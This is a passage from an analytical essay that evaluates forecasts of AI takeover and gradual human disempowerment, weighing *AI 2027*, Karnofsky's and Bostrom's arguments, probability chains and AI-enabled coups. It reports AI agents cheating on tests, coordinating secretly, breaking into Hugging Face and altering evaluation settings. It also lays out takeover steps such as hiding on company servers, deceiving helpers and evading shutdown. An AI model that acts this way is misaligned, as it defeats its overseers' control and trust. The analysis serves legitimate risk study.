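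Competition can also make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that systems that do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. If ten companies run AI agents and the most aggressive agent wins the most business, the other nine companies have a reason to copy it. A forecaster who relies on competition to keep AI under control should explain why competition would not reward power-seeking.

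### How far ahead anyone can see

Some claims about superintelligence assume that enough thinking can replace evidence. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of video of a falling apple. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, cites this claim as an example of overstating what intelligence alone can do.

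At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Einstein's theory and Newton's disagree about that distance by about one part in a billion, a gap narrower than an atom and far too small for a webcam to record. Yudkowsky claimed only that Einstein's theory would be among the hypotheses under consideration, and he may be right, but the video could not show which hypothesis was true.

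A superintelligence would still need experiments to gain some kinds of knowledge. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) separates knowledge from intelligence and proposes that the need to verify ideas by experiment limits how much greater intelligence can speed up progress. Faster thinking helps only until researchers have to wait for experiments, as happens in AI research when computing power is short.

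Chaotic systems limit prediction even when the theory is right. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors double every *T* days, a forecast is useful for

*T* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days

where *e* is the error in today's measurements and *E* is the error at which the forecast becomes useless. Suppose errors double every two days and become useless when they are 32 times their starting size. That is five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days.

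| Accuracy of today's measurements | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Current | 10 days |
| 10 times better | 17 days |
| 1,000 times better | 30 days |
| 1 million times better | 50 days |

A thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds only 20 days to the forecast. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this suggests, because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large storms, and meteorologists usually put the limit at about two weeks. Grace expects AI probably won't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic too, an AI could not rely on a plan that requires knowing exactly what a particular official will do three months later.

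Even without accurate forecasts, an AI could choose plans that work in many possible futures, just as people build roofs without predicting when it will rain. It could also watch events and correct its course. In the example above, an error grows 32-fold in ten days but only by 41 percent in one day, so a planner can keep it from growing by removing 29 percent of it each day.

To make those corrections, the AI needs fresh information and a way to act on it. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a secret plan that must run for months without adjustment, but a much smaller one to an AI that people have already connected to cameras, accounts and machines.

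### Power to act and power over people

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Adam Bales, 2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too.

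The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that things such as money and technology help with almost any goal. This is a reason to seek power-to, the ability to achieve goals, so it doesn't follow that people would lose power. A forecaster who predicts that loss must show either that AI systems would seek power over people, or that the systems would harm people in gaining or using power-to.

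| What people lose | Example | What a forecaster must show |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from illegitimate control (domination) | AI systems force people to work for them | They need human labour or fear human resistance, and force works better than trade |
| The means to build a good life (incapacitation) | AI systems take most of the farmland and electricity | They want resources without limit and can take what people need |
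| Influence over the future of civilisation (disenfranchisement) | People live comfortably while AI systems make all the large decisions | They have large, long-term goals and control most of the resources or institutions |

To dominate people, an AI must be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is capable enough to overpower them but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. A much more capable AI might have no use for human workers and no reason to control them, though it could still harm people by taking their resources.

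Whether an AI would do better by force or by trade depends on how likely force is to succeed. Suppose an AI could gain 100 units of resources by force, but would lose the 200 it already has if it failed. Trade would bring it 30 units at no risk. With a 60 percent chance of success, force has an expected loss of 20 units (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), so trade is better. Force is better only if the chance of success is above about 77 percent. People can therefore make an attempt less attractive by improving their chances of stopping it or by making trade more rewarding. This works only if the AI weighs gains and losses in roughly this way.

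Even an AI that would benefit from power might not do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems to want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the common informal argument nor a leading mathematical one shows that they would.

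As part of his case, he asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, which shows that it recognised the moral problem. But the answer is weak evidence of how an agent would act when working for days with real tools, because a system can describe the right action in a conversation and still do something else.

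*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) divides the remaining argument into steps: the AI seeks power, it succeeds, its success disempowers humanity, and the result is a catastrophe. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. For example, an AI that tries to copy itself to another computer has sought power, but an ordinary password may stop it.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, so he leaves the question open.

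### Bostrom's list and the chess master

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six powers: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Chapman is therefore wrong if he means that nobody has named the powers. Most of them suggest a way for an AI to turn capability into a position of power. Hacking could give it computers and money, manipulation could give it human helpers, and technology research could give it better machines. Bostrom added that an AI good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other five.

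The list omits how much better than people an AI would have to be at each task. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because two careful people always draw. The proofs of 2026 showed that mathematics has a good deal. The outcome of a contest such as hacking depends on the gap between attacker and defender, and defenders can use AI too. Evaluators can test the listed abilities separately, so a forecaster who relies on one of these abilities should state the level the AI must reach.

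Defenders of the forecasts often reply with an analogy to chess. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can predict who will win without predicting the moves. Anyone who could predict all the grandmaster's moves would be as good as the grandmaster. By the same reasoning, people cannot expect to know exactly how a superintelligence would defeat them.

This is a sound objection to critics who demand the exact moves. Chess ratings even turn it into a number. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

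1 / (1 + 10^(−*d* / 400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99.

But these predictions rest on many recorded games, played under fixed rules, in which both sides start with the same pieces. An AI in a data centre starts at a disadvantage, like a player missing some pieces, because people own the building and control the electricity. A large enough advantage in skill can overcome such a handicap. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. But people learned this by playing the games, and nobody has a comparable record of contests between AI systems and governments. A forecaster who uses the chess argument doesn't have to predict each move, but still has to give evidence about the AI's advantage in skill and its starting position.

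### Reasons to leave out detail

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes how deeper understanding of the world leads to technologies with ever more power to improve and to damage it. It also explains why people who take the danger seriously may leave out the details. A method described precisely enough to convince a sceptic could also help someone use it. And if the danger depends on a future discovery, no one can give the details yet.

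The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, the basis of nuclear weapons, in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't yet know which element would sustain the reaction, because nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. A critic who asked him for a full mechanism in 1935 could not have got one, partly because Szilard was keeping quiet and partly because nobody yet knew it.

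Readers can't tell a forecaster who is withholding a mechanism from one who doesn't have one, so they should not raise their estimate of the danger just because someone claims to know a secret. The forecaster can give the details to a few qualified people, who test them and publish only the result. For example, if the forecaster claims that an agent with one employee's login could take over an insurer's payment system within a day, a security team could try this on a copy of the system and report whether it worked, how long it took and which defence failed.

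### When it is fair to demand a mechanism

A demand for detail is too strict if it would also have led people to reject warnings that turned out to be right. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin could breed resistant microbes. He could not say which mutations would occur or in which hospitals, but he knew from laboratory tests that exposing microbes to weak doses made them resistant.

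Readers can reasonably ask anyone who forecasts that AI systems will take control for evidence that the systems can get access nobody meant to give them, or keep working after an order to stop. The forecaster doesn't need to predict which employee the systems will deceive. If developers have fixed a weakness since a test revealed it, the forecaster should explain why another is likely to remain.

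Arguments that AI will take control can also prove too much. Grace rewrites the case for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no single person can. By the same reasoning, corporations will destroy humanity, yet people generally manage to keep them under some control. A forecaster can reply that corporations rely on employees who may refuse orders, and that they cannot copy their best workers. Those are good replies, but the forecast then depends on AI systems not needing human cooperation, and the argument should include that step.

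The number of possible routes to control also affects how much a criticism lowers the overall probability. If three independent routes lead to the same outcome, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. Completely refuting one route lowers this only to 19 percent, yet critics treat the failure of one scenario as the failure of all of them. Forecasters often overlook how quickly a chain of likely steps becomes unlikely. If a scenario needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the scenario has only a 33 percent chance.

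The evidence people need also depends on the decision they face. Suppose an insurer can spend $50,000 on a limit that prevents its AI agent from making unauthorised payments. If there is a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million without the limit, the expected loss is $100,000, so the limit is worth buying even though it will probably never be needed. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost vastly more, so justifying it would take much stronger evidence or a much larger possible loss. Thorstad similarly argues that the unprecedented public concern about AI catastrophe should rest on a correspondingly strong argument.

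Sceptics who forecast that people will stay in control also carry a burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter that keeping control of AI without relying on its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Such a claim needs an account of how people will notice a problem, have the authority to intervene and act in time. In the flash crash of 2010, people had the authority but could not act in time. A company that says it can shut down its agents should be able to report how long the shutdown took in its last unannounced drill, and whether every copy stopped.

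### Questions to ask about a forecast of control

- What can the AI system do, and which accounts, machines and people can it already reach?
- Which power would people lose: freedom from control, the means to live well, or influence over the future?
- How would the system gain the access it lacks, and how much better than people with AI tools would it have to be?
- Why would it, or its owner, choose force or deception over trade?
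- Who would try to stop it, including the owners of rival systems, and why would they fail?
- Which of these steps has someone demonstrated, even on a small scale?
- What result, by what date, would count against the forecast?

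## How AI systems could take control against people's wishes

Most forecasts of a takeover leave such questions open. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that examined the infrastructure and politics a takeover would depend on. Three widely read accounts published outside the journals do describe steps by which a takeover could happen.

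### Three accounts that supply steps

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because they could rival people in number. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines the first AI that can do any job people can do remotely, and assumes it arrives around 2036. He supposes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

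The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 30 million if each copy needs ten times as much computing power, which was the central estimate in the report Karnofsky drew on. If the computing power per copy stays the same but the training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about the largest that outsiders had estimated by the end of 2025, the number falls to 160,000.

In the rest of Karnofsky's scenario, the copies earn money, rent more computers and recruit human helpers through payment, deception or threats. The helpers acquire property where the AI systems can run without anyone shutting them down. The systems then build up enough weapons, or enough control over other people's equipment, to win a conflict. Karnofsky deliberately leaves out why the systems would want a conflict.

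*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which an AI system develops a motive to take control. A company automates programming and then AI research, and trains its systems mainly to succeed at tasks. Its tests catch only the lies that people or weaker AI systems can check, so the company ends up with a system that aims to keep growing and avoid shutdown. Staff find signs of this, but the company carries on because the signs are ambiguous and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The system designs a successor to serve its own aims, and officials find the successor so useful that they give it authority over weapons and robot factories. By 2030 the successor no longer needs people, and it kills almost all of them. In a second ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

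Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus mainly on AI's goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Developers train a model until its behaviour looks right rather than writing its aims directly, so it can end up with aims that only resemble the intended ones. The book compares this to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. In the book's illustration, a far more capable AI with such aims gets money and computers over the internet, uses people for physical work, and builds technology that makes them unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident of the outcome than of any particular path to it.

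### Objections to *AI 2027*, and how its dates have fared

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the scenario presents five AI systems, each more impressive than the last, without explaining how developers build them. The second, for example, improves by training on data produced by copies of itself. Marcus accepts that this works in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and code, but says nobody knows how to produce reliable data on what would happen in a drone war between India and Pakistan.

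The AI Futures Project answered a similar objection from Narayanan and Kapoor by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less data than today's models. The example shows that such learning is possible, but not that a company will achieve it by a particular date.

Marcus also complains that the scenario is vivid rather than likely. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a general one, although adding details cannot make a story more probable. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts this trade-off in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety. He says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, because a specific hypothesis is useful even when it is unlikely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead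 author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for the key events, but his median estimate was 2028, a year later than the title suggests.

His team has since checked the scenario several times. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of check (2026) | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Forecast at the time |
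|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% of the predicted pace | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: 2029 |
| April | Not given | Mid-2028 |
| August | 70–90% of the predicted pace | November 2027 |
| November | AI's contribution to research 5 months *ahead*, if METR is right | All the authors: AI that can replace a company's human researchers, probably in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the details behind the first row. In the scenario, models scored 85 percent on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. According to a critique at Second Thoughts, most of the measures behind the 65 percent are poor guides to what AI can do in practice.

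In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them again, but also recorded a clear miss. In the scenario, China's government merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but Lifland and his colleagues saw no sign of this.

The November forecast depends largely on METR's heavily redacted estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, because of AI, progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. A model that gave the present speed-up such a low probability deserves limited trust about next year, and it could be wrong in either direction.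 The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down.

Others have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Marcus correctly predicted that agents would not be great at AI research by the end of 2025, but wrongly expected them to remain in a "just a demo" phase for years.

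The checks so far cover the scenario's predictions about capability, money and politics. Its first serious conflict between an AI and its developers comes in September 2027. The scenario's record to date is therefore useful evidence about the pace of AI research but very little evidence about a takeover. Judging the takeover forecast requires examining each step toward a takeover separately.

### Conflicting goals and coordination

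A takeover requires AI systems with goals that conflict with people's, survive training and stay hidden during tests. Current models sometimes pursue a high score instead of doing what their developers intended. In tests that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, agents cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. But cheating on a task is very different from seeking power over people. METR's October review of Anthropic's models rated the risk of catastrophe from conflicting goals as low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. However, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

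Developers can look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Blind audits are another way to find bad intentions. In an exercise that Anthropic described in 2025, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and three of four other teams found it. If auditors caught nearly every planted goal with few false alarms, and kept doing so as models improved, it would seem unlikely that a model could hide bad intentions from its developers. Some doubt would remain, because a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

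Karnofsky's argument also requires that millions of copies act together and keep it secret. METR found that in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, so this was not an attempt to take control. But it shows that agents can coordinate without people telling them to.

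Large human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a person, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be less than 1 in 1,000. But copies of one model may all make the same choice, in which case 700 are no more likely to alert someone than one is. Developers can restrict communication between agents and use a different company's model to monitor them. They can also test agents by staging invitations to collude. If agents reliably reported these invitations, even when they couldn't tell them from real ones, large-scale secret coordination would be hard to sustain.

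### Computers, money and networks

A developer can switch off copies of an AI system that run only on its own chips. To escape this, the copies need computers elsewhere or a way to misuse the developer's computers without anyone noticing. Either way, running 100,000 copies at $5 an hour each would cost $12 million a day. The copies would have to earn or steal that money, or hide the expense in someone's accounts.

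Karnofsky thinks AI systems could hide that they had taken control by appearing to work for the company while using its servers for their own ends. A small precedent came in July 2026 when, according to OpenAI, five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents, although *AI 2027* depicted its leading company as better protected by then.

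Keeping the number of copies small does not fully solve the problem. Karnofsky points out that if there were few advanced AI systems and many ordinary computers, a single escaped system would have plenty of machines to rent and little competition for them. Cloud companies can check who their large customers are, and developers can account for every hour of chip use. A developer could test its monitoring by having a trusted team start unauthorised jobs without warning. If staff found every such job within an hour over a full year, and cloud companies did equally well, AI systems would have few places to run unnoticed.

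Of the steps an AI system would need to take control, breaking into other people's networks has the strongest evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, and can keep the controls of power stations and weapons off any network that an AI agent can reach. To show that defenders can block this step, evaluators would have to repeat the test on copies of real networks, against alert defenders with equally good AI, and find that the attacks fail.

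### Influence over people

An AI without a body needs people to sign leases, move equipment and give orders, at least at first. The most dramatic versions of this step involve an AI that can talk anyone into anything. *AI 2027* avoids that assumption. Its authors think their story would work even if the AI were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already have reasons to rely on it. (A handover could happen without any deception.)

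Evidence from 2026 does not suggest that AI persuasion is irresistible. OpenAI reported in October that an Iranian influence campaign used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which drew little attention. Second Thoughts quotes one of the scenario's authors conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". But these cases involve strangers reading posts, and a trusted adviser who talks to an official every day has a much better chance of persuading them. AI systems are already good at one-to-one argument, as the quiz experiment showed when Claude outdid paid human persuaders.

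Organisations can protect themselves with rules they already use against fraud, such as requiring two signatures on large payments. They can also confirm unusual orders in person and consult advisers who do not use the same model. A useful test would have AI systems and skilled human impostors each try to get unauthorised approvals from trained staff. If the staff refused almost all of the AI systems' attempts over months of contact, a forecaster could no longer assume that an AI would find human helpers. Some people might still help an AI willingly, for money or out of conviction.

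### Physical production and force

To survive without people, an AI system would need machines that can repair power lines and make chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI in *AI 2027* can safely move against people only once the economy is automated enough to run without them. In the scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That annual rate is roughly 22 times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, which the International Federation of Robotics put at about 542,000. Marcus doubts that car factories could switch to making robots so easily. The AI Futures Project concedes that there are more barriers in industry than in offices, but expects AI to help overcome them.

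Robots are improving. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Even 96 percent is low for unsupervised work. A robot that succeeds at each step 96 percent of the time would complete a 20-step repair in only 44 percent of attempts. It would do better if it noticed its mistakes and tried again, but someone would still have to maintain it.

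Current robots are far from replacing the people who keep data centres running. This makes a takeover that ends with self-sufficient machines unlikely in the next year or two, unless AI speeds up manufacturing enormously. An AI's reliance on people offers less protection against its use of force. It could threaten people with existing weapons, or through soldiers who believe its orders are genuine. An AI that misjudged how much it needed people could also do terrible damage before its power supply failed. To reduce these risks, governments can require human authorisation for weapons, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.

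Inspectors could also measure how much an AI depends on people by recording how long a data centre, its power station and its suppliers can run before a person has to fix something. As long as that time is days or weeks, an AI can't carry out a plan that requires it to survive alone. If it rises to a year, most of the protection against such a plan is gone.

### How to combine the links

If each of the six links has an 80 percent chance of holding and the links are independent, the whole chain has a 26 percent chance of holding. With three independent routes like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 percent. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and the evidence above does not justify it for robots.

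The links tend to hold or fail together, because some causes affect several at once. A very capable AI would be better at hacking, persuasion and earning money, while a careless developer would be worse at detecting bad goals and at guarding its chips. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, the AI far outclasses the defenders and each link has a 95 percent chance of holding. In the other, the defenders keep up and each link has a 65 percent chance. Each link's average chance is still 80 percent, but the chance that they all hold rises from 26 to 41 percent.

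The same dependence means that extra routes add less to the chance that at least one succeeds. With three independent routes at 41 percent each, that chance would be 79 percent. With three routes that share these two worlds, it is only 60 percent, because all three probably fail in the world where defenders keep up. A requirement that all the routes share can also be the best target for defence. If every route needs an AI system whose goals conflict with people's, a reliable way to prevent such goals blocks all three, while a perfect defence against hacking may leave two open.

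In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had already happened, so the probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps depend on each other. The last column below, which is not his, shows one set of changes that would double his total.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | One way to double the total |
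|---|---|---|
| Companies can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at important tasks | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 92% |
| AI that never seeks power is much harder to build than AI that only looks safe enough to use | 40% | 46% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 46% |
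| That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 10% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith doubled his total to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to five of the estimates in the table are enough to do this, so he was right to call his original figure "highly-unstable". The method is most useful for locating a disagreement, since two people can compare their estimates row by row. It also helps people see which estimates new evidence should change. Evidence that AI is arriving sooner, for example, does not by itself make the later steps more likely. If the progress of 2026 persuaded someone to raise only the first row from 65 to 95 percent, the total would go from 5 to 7.5 percent.

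Marcus's calculation shows that a long chain of conditions can also make an outcome look too unlikely. He gives *AI 2027* eight critical conditions, each with a 5 percent chance, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The result is about 4 in 100 billion. But once a company has an AI that excels at AI research, the next few advances each have a better than 5 percent chance. If the first condition has a 5 percent chance and each later one has a 70 percent chance given those before it, the total is 0.4 percent, which is 100 million times higher. That is still small, and it applies only to this one scenario.

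Critics who dismiss an AI takeover because it needs many steps are also making a forecast with many steps, since people would have to keep control every year. If people have a 99 percent chance of keeping control in each year, given that they have kept it so far, their chance of keeping it for 30 years is about 74 percent.

Believers more often make the opposite mistake and assume that a vivid story is likely. *AI 2027* specifies the month when the AI surpasses its developers and the number of votes by which a committee lets it continue. The chance that events will follow that script is close to zero, as with any script so detailed. To estimate the chance of a takeover, a reader has to remove the details that could be different, such as the vote, the Chinese rival and the year, and judge how likely the remaining steps are.

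## How people and institutions could hand control over

Managers, ministers and voters could give decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take those decisions back. This could happen without a fight for control or any AI with hostile goals, even if the systems do exactly what their owners ask.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known version of this argument. It goes roughly like this:

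1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. AI that does this work more cheaply reduces the need, and competition punishes anyone who holds back.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and votes and purchases lose some of their force.
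5. The losses spread. For example, companies that earn most of the money can use it to influence laws and public opinion.
6. Eventually people cannot reverse the process.

Taxes show how the second step works. More than 80 percent of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, and much of that is tax on wages, so a government that impoverishes its workers loses much of its own income. A government that collected the same money from a few AI companies would lose little revenue if millions of citizens stopped working in protest.

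Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that it generally does not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country's institutions when the money arrives may therefore matter as much as where the money comes from.

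For the third step, MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* gives an example. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the group Yudkowsky co-founded, though the essay presents only its author's views.) Two investment firms use equally good AI to choose trades. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money.

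The example leaves out what happens when the AI is wrong. If trading without checks earns an extra $200 million a year but carries a 10 percent annual chance of a $3 billion loss, the expected loss is $300 million a year, and the careful firm does better on average. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $400 million in about 45 minutes, and a rival soon took it over. A firm gains a competitive advantage by dropping its checks only when the checks cost more than the losses they prevent, or when someone else bears the losses. Regulators can also require every firm to make the same checks, so that no firm loses business to rivals that skip them.

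The argument does not require people to become poor. Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A forecaster who expects absolute disempowerment has to explain why governments would not share the new wealth.

### Votes, resistance and deference

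The most obvious reply is that people keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation through which AI systems could own property, says that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". That is a real safeguard, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument can't simply assume it will fail. But a vote changes what a government does only if the winners can get their decisions carried out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring that influence.

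Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, people lose their jobs, their status and their say, yet nobody organises against it. He expects movements and counter-movements, differences between countries, and trends that reverse. He also thinks that expecting very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before such AI exists.

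This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but resistance might still fail, because people who no longer supply the labour or the taxes have less to withhold. The result depends on timing. Workers who strike while an employer still needs them can win rules that last, but the same strike ten years later might do the employer no harm. A forecaster should therefore say whether the opposition would come before the loss of leverage.

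People can also follow a machine's advice without losing power to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference as a problem only if it distorts people's view of reality, their values or their actions. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play. The players agreed to the coach's power, it serves their careers, and they can leave the team, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

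### Why switching off gets harder

According to the MIRI essay, people will give AI systems control of power grids, finance and other infrastructure "willingly and enthusiastically". Companies connect the best available model to whatever it can improve, so the first system capable of threatening humanity will probably be running much of the economy already and would not need to break in.

The essay then argues that people won't disconnect it in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

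Switching AI off also does more harm as more people rely on it. In one of the essay's examples, a hospital that saved 100 patients a week saves 200 with AI, so removing the AI would lead to 100 more deaths a week. Suppose a one-week pause would prevent a possible disaster that would kill 10 million people. If one hospital uses the AI, the pause saves lives on average as long as the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000, but if 1,000 hospitals use it, the chance has to be above 1 in 100. Evidence that would have justified a pause at the start is no longer enough, even though the danger is the same.

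The essay goes too far when it calls a quick, coordinated response to a rogue AI "realistically impossible". On 11 September 2001, US authorities ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and stopped nearly all civil flights within hours. In 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash. In both cases the danger was obvious, people had already died, a few authorities could give the order, and travellers had other ways to get around. Responders would have none of these advantages with an AI system that gave no clear warning and that hospitals and banks in many countries could not work without. Forecasters can judge how hard a system would be to switch off by asking who has the authority to do it and how long its users could cope without it.

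### People who use AI to seize power

AI could also help people take power from others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize a state without the many people whose cooperation a coup now requires. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

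A rough calculation shows how much those refusals matter. If a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, that chance rises to 64 percent. Commanders watch each other and tend to change sides together, so 1 percent is too low, but replacing them with obedient AI systems would still raise the chance that everyone obeys.

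Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a few people could use AI to stage a coup. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then use, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. None of these requires an AI with goals of its own, and the first two work better the more reliably the AI obeys. Making AI obedient is the natural defence against a takeover by AI, but it does not prevent people from using AI in a coup. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful models for more than one group.

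Forecasters should judge the claim that AI could enable a coup separately from the claim of gradual disempowerment, because the evidence for each is different. Investigators can look for the two things such a coup would require, which are AI systems in control of weapons, police or the machinery of government, and people who want to use those systems illegally. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if everyone obeyed the law.

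### The dispute over deliberate handover

If human leaders can misuse AI, perhaps AI should be able to refuse them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that ends with AI able to do this. *AI 2040* describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

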